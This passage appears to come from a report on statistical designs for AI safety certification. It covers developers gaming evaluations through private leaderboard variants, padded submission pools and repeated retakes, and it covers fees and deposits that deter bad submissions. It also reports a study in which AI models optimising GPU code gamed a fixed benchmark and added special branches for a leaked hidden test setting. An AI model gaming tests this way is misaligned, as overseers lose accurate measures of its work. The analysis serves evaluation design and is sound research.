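The official p-value is still valid if the organisation draws fresh prompts that the developer cannot see or predict, and does so after the developer has committed to a version. A system at the bar then passes the four-failure cutoff 2.9 percent of the time, whether it was the developer's first attempt or the best of a thousand. Choosing the best version can help the organisation, because when the versions' true failure rates differ, the chosen version tends to be one of the safer ones.

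The p-value is invalid if the developer practised on the official prompts. In the example, the best of the twenty versions would then pass 44 percent of the time. The result is also misleading if the developer reports its own practice score, or if users get a different version from the one tested.

Hidden tests can still be predictable. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three AI models write programs for graphics chips, without asking them to cheat, and kept whichever version ran fastest on a fixed group of settings. Of the 53 programs that became at least 5 percent faster, 16 showed little or no gain, or gave wrong answers, on a setting the search had not measured. One program ran eight times as fast as the original on the measured settings but 10 percent slower than the original on the new one.

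In three tasks, the instructions accidentally revealed the hidden setting. Some programs included a special branch for it, which let them pass the final check too. Those branches disappeared when Gallego removed the disclosure. The experiment measured speed rather than safety, but a developer who can guess the official topics could prepare for them in much the same way.

A developer can also correct its own score before paying for an official test. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called SIREN. The developer stops searching, keeps a shortlist of versions and takes a set of questions it did not use in the search. SIREN repeatedly splits these questions in two, uses one half to weight the versions and the other half to score them, then averages the results.

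Researchers tested SIREN on exam questions in mathematics and law, using eleven open models and two automatic ways of improving prompts. Scoring the winner on the same questions used to pick it gave results averaging 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above the reference value, depending on the subject and method. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference value.

Only part of that gap is luck. SIREN's weights are so even that a version scoring five points higher than another gets only about 5 percent more weight, so the reference value roughly reflects the average version on the shortlist. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly picked a winner on half the questions and scored it on the other half, the results were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's original score. This drop is probably a better estimate of the luck.

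### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers had tested many unreleased models there and published only the score of the one they chose to release. It counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. Meta's appeared shortly before it released Llama 4. According to the paper's conference abstract, one developer tested 27 variants before making one model public, in second place.

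The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to measure the effect of luck. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The paper's simulation is less convincing, because it puts the gain from picking the best of ten variants at about 100 points in one place and the best of twenty at only about 50 in another. Several authors work for Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard.

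Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation relied on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new users vote. A model with an 11-point advantage would win about 52 percent of votes against an otherwise equal model, compared with 64 percent for a 100-point advantage. Arena also said that any developer could test privately, that it had published its policy in March 2024, and that the scores of the two identical copies were within the margin of error. The scores were within that margin, but a developer with many entries still benefits from chance differences of that size.

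The blogger Simon Willison objected that Arena's first response did not address developers being free to hide the scores of the variants they dropped. Those scores could also matter to a safety decision, since a system deserves more suspicion than its own score suggests if its 26 other variants all did badly.

Meta's entry also differed from the model that people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a version customised for human preference. More votes on that entry would have reduced the role of luck, but they would not have measured the downloadable model.

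Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers can still test several variants privately. If a model collected votes before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. Those new votes serve the same purpose as a fresh official test. Developers also cannot stop the test of a public model once it has begun, even if the early results are poor.

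### Padding the pool

Under the BH rule, a developer can help a weak system pass by submitting strong ones alongside it. In the running example, the system with five failures has a p-value of 0.066 and does not pass. Suppose its developer adds twenty systems that refuse every request and so never produce a harmful response. The pool now has forty systems, and the one with five failures ranks 29th. Its limit is now 29 × 0.10/40, or 0.0725, which is above its p-value, so it passes.

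The p-values and the guarantee are still valid, because the twenty additions do meet the bar. But nobody will use the additions, and the share of bad systems among the others that pass can be far above 10 percent. Suppose all twenty original systems are exactly at the bar, with independent results. At least one of these passes in 5.3 percent of rounds without the additions and in 44 percent with them. Every original system that passes is bad, but the false discovery rate is only about 2.7 percent because the additions dilute the mistakes.

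The BH limit never exceeds q, which is 0.10 here, so no system with a p-value above 0.10 can pass, however many systems the developer adds. The system with six failures has a p-value of 0.129, so it still does not pass. At worst, padding turns the BH rule into a separate 10 percent test of each system. If the organisation also sets a maximum p-value of 0.05 in advance, the system with five failures does not pass either.

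Padding would also let more of the original systems pass under the e-BH rule, seven instead of five. It does not help under Holm's method, because once the twenty additions have passed, the original systems face the same limits as before. An organisation that prefers BH can require every entry to be a real product that meets a minimum standard of usefulness. This would exclude systems that refuse everything.

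A developer could also submit hopeless entries to make a rival fail, since they lower the BH limit at every rank.

### Retaking the test

A developer whose system fails can ask for another test with fresh prompts. Each test is valid by itself, but a bad system with a 5 percent chance of passing each time has about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of passing at least once in ten attempts, and more than a 50 percent chance in fourteen. Fresh prompts don't prevent this, because the system can pass by luck even if the developer learns nothing from earlier tests.

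deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, considers AI systems that regulators withdraw and that later apply again. Running the same 5 percent test at each return, which deVadoss describes as the de facto practice, places no limit on the chance of an eventual mistake. One alternative is to give the system a total error budget and spend half of what remains on each attempt. With a budget of 5 percent, the first attempt gets 2.5 percent, the second gets 1.25 percent, and so on. A bad system's chance of ever passing then stays at or below 5 percent.

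For the 1,000-prompt test, the budget works out as follows:

| Attempt | Error allowed | Most failures allowed | Chance that a system at 0.2% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 3 | 86% |
| 3 | 0.63% | 2 | 68% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 1 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.04% | 0 | 14% |
| 11 | 0.002% | none can pass | 0% |

deVadoss warns that halving eventually starves a system of any chance to pass. This matters little for a good system that only needs to pass once, since one with a 0.2 percent failure rate has about a 98 percent chance of passing within two attempts. It matters more for a system that needs a new test after every update.

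Alpha-investing suits that system better, because each pass restores some of the error allowance. But it gives the regulator a limit on roughly the share of approvals that are bad, rather than on the chance of any bad approval. A developer could also pad its submissions with plainly safe systems to earn allowance for a doubtful one.

If the system has not changed, the organisation can continue the old e-process instead of starting a new test. The earlier failures still count, and one 5 percent limit covers all the attempts.

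### Registration and limits on entries

An error budget works only if the organisation knows which submissions come from the same product. Otherwise, a developer could resubmit a rejected system under a new name, or split one product into ten to get ten budgets. Registration makes this harder by requiring the developer to list, before testing begins, each system it will submit, the model underneath and the intended use. The organisation then records every result and counts a withdrawal as a failure. *The Leaderboard Illusion* similarly recommended that Arena permanently publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time.

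The organisation can also limit each developer to one family of related systems and test one representative system from it. In the running example, padding would then require at least thirteen developers to cooperate.

For firms with several products, deVadoss suggests a single error budget that the firm can divide as it likes. A firm with a budget of 5 percent could assign 4 percent to its main product and 1 percent to another, and the chance of any bad approval would still be at most 5 percent. But the regulator has to know which firm is behind each product, so a developer could get around the limit by using several shell companies.

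### When bad candidates are worth submitting

Whether a developer submits a bad system at all depends partly on money. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, analyse this problem for a drug regulator. A company that knows its drug does not work will stay out, if it cares only about average profit, when:

chance that a bad drug passes × reward for approval ≤ cost of the test

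Suppose a trial costs $10 million and approves 5 percent of ineffective drugs and 80 percent of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug would receive $5 million on average, less than the cost of the trial, so it doesn't apply and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, that company gains $40 million on average by applying. If companies then submit twenty ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs would be ineffective.

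Now suppose the regulator approves only 0.5 percent of ineffective drugs. If the same companies kept applying and the test still approved 80 percent of effective drugs, 11 percent of approved drugs would be ineffective. But applying with an ineffective drug now brings in only $5 million on average, so companies don't submit ineffective drugs and none are approved. The approval threshold therefore determines which drugs companies submit as well as which ones pass.

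Bates and colleagues applied the condition to simplified versions of US drug rules, with trial costs of $50 million. If the regulator requires two successful trials, testing a placebo is profitable only when approval is worth more than about $80 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, the figure falls to about $1 billion. The researchers worry that looser standards would attract ineffective drugs in the most profitable markets.

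They also show that a regulator can cap a company's earnings from a product at the test's cost times the product's e-value, instead of making an all-or-nothing decision. A bad product's e-value averages at most 1, so its maker cannot expect to earn more than the test cost. If an AI safety test cost $10,000, the systems with three failures in the running example could earn up to about $240,000 each, and those with one failure up to about $6.2 million.

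#### Uncertain developers and longer contracts

In the $100 million case, every approved drug works only because companies know whether their own drugs work. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, allow for companies that are unsure. At that reward, a company breaks even by testing a drug with a 6.7 percent chance of working, because the drug's overall chance of approval is 10 percent. If every drug tested had that chance of working, about 47 percent of approved drugs would be ineffective, which Shi and colleagues prove is the worst possible share for these figures. Their bound gives no guarantee once the chance of approving an ineffective drug reaches the ratio of cost to reward. Companies that dislike risk are less likely to apply.

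A threshold can also be too strict. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model companies that choose the size of their trials. In their model, makers of bad products don't seek approval when the p-value threshold is below a critical value. Lowering the threshold further prevents no more bad approvals, but it deters makers of good products with low revenue. Using rough public figures, Hossain et al. estimate that the critical value for a cancer drug with $5 billion in revenue is between 0.1 and 0.2, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

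*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the argument to tests that a developer can stop at any time. If the reward comes at the end, bad developers cannot profit on average exactly when the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process. The regulator can also pay in stages, as long as the payments, each divided by the e-value that triggers it, add up to no more than the entry cost. If entry cost $10,000, a developer could receive market access worth $100,000 when its e-value first reached 20, and another $1 million at 200. A developer with a bad system would receive at most $5,000 on average from each stage.

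### What carries over to AI developers

The basic condition applies to any developer that pays for a test and profits from approval, but the test may cost much less for AI. Suppose an AI safety test costs the developer $10,000 and approval is worth $10 million. With the four-failure cutoff, a system at the bar has a 2.9 percent chance of passing, so the expected value of taking the test is about $287,000 before subtracting its cost. Even with no limit on retakes, a drug company with a 5 percent chance of passing would need an average of twenty $50 million trials, or $1 billion, to get a bad drug approved. The AI developer could take twenty tests for $200,000.

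A developer can also create a new candidate just by changing a prompt or a setting, so the supply of bad systems may be almost unlimited.

Other assumptions partly hold for AI. Developers know more about their systems than the organisation does, but they do not know the true failure rates, so the model in which companies are uncertain about their products is more realistic. A developer's reward also depends on what happens after approval. Hossain and colleagues argue that an ineffective drug is unlikely to become a blockbuster because monitoring would expose it. Monitoring and legal liability could similarly reduce the profit from a bad AI system, but by less if its failures are rare or hard to trace.

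In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) apply this approach to AI providers that pay an entry fee and whose earnings are capped. They prove that a regulator can keep out all bad providers and attract all good ones only if every random mixture of bad systems is also bad. A single bar on the average failure rate meets this condition, but separate bars for several harms may not. Suppose the bar is 1 percent for each of two harms. One model fails 1.8 percent of the time on the first harm and never on the second, and another does the reverse. A service that picks between them with equal probability fails 0.9 percent of the time on each harm, so it meets both bars even though neither model does.

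Under the BH rule, one provider's outcome depends on the others, but their model assumes it does not. In the large pools described earlier, the rule allowed five failures when 80 percent of systems were safe and three when 20 percent were. With a $10 million reward, submitting a system at the bar is worth about $660,000 in the mostly safe pool and $100,000 in the mostly unsafe one. When more bad systems enter the pool, submitting another becomes less attractive, but it is still worth ten times the cost of the test.

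That influx also hurts good developers, because the stricter cutoff lowers the share of safe systems that pass from about 98 to 86 percent.

To make bad submissions unprofitable in the $10,000 example, the organisation would have to reduce their chance of passing to 0.1 percent. With 1,000 prompts, it could allow at most one failure, and a system with a 0.2 percent failure rate would pass only 41 percent of the time. With 3,000 prompts, it could allow 14 failures while keeping bad submissions to the same 0.1 percent chance, and the system with a 0.2 percent failure rate would almost always pass.

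The organisation could instead keep the 1,000-prompt test with the four-failure cutoff and charge a fee. A fee of $277,000 would bring the total cost to $287,000, but it would keep out good systems with little commercial value, such as free open models. A refundable deposit of about $285,000 would deter bad submissions as well as the fee would. The developer of a system with a 0.2 percent failure rate would lose the deposit only about 5 percent of the time, at an average cost of about $15,000. Small developers might still struggle to raise the deposit, and the organisation would have to estimate what approval is worth to each applicant.
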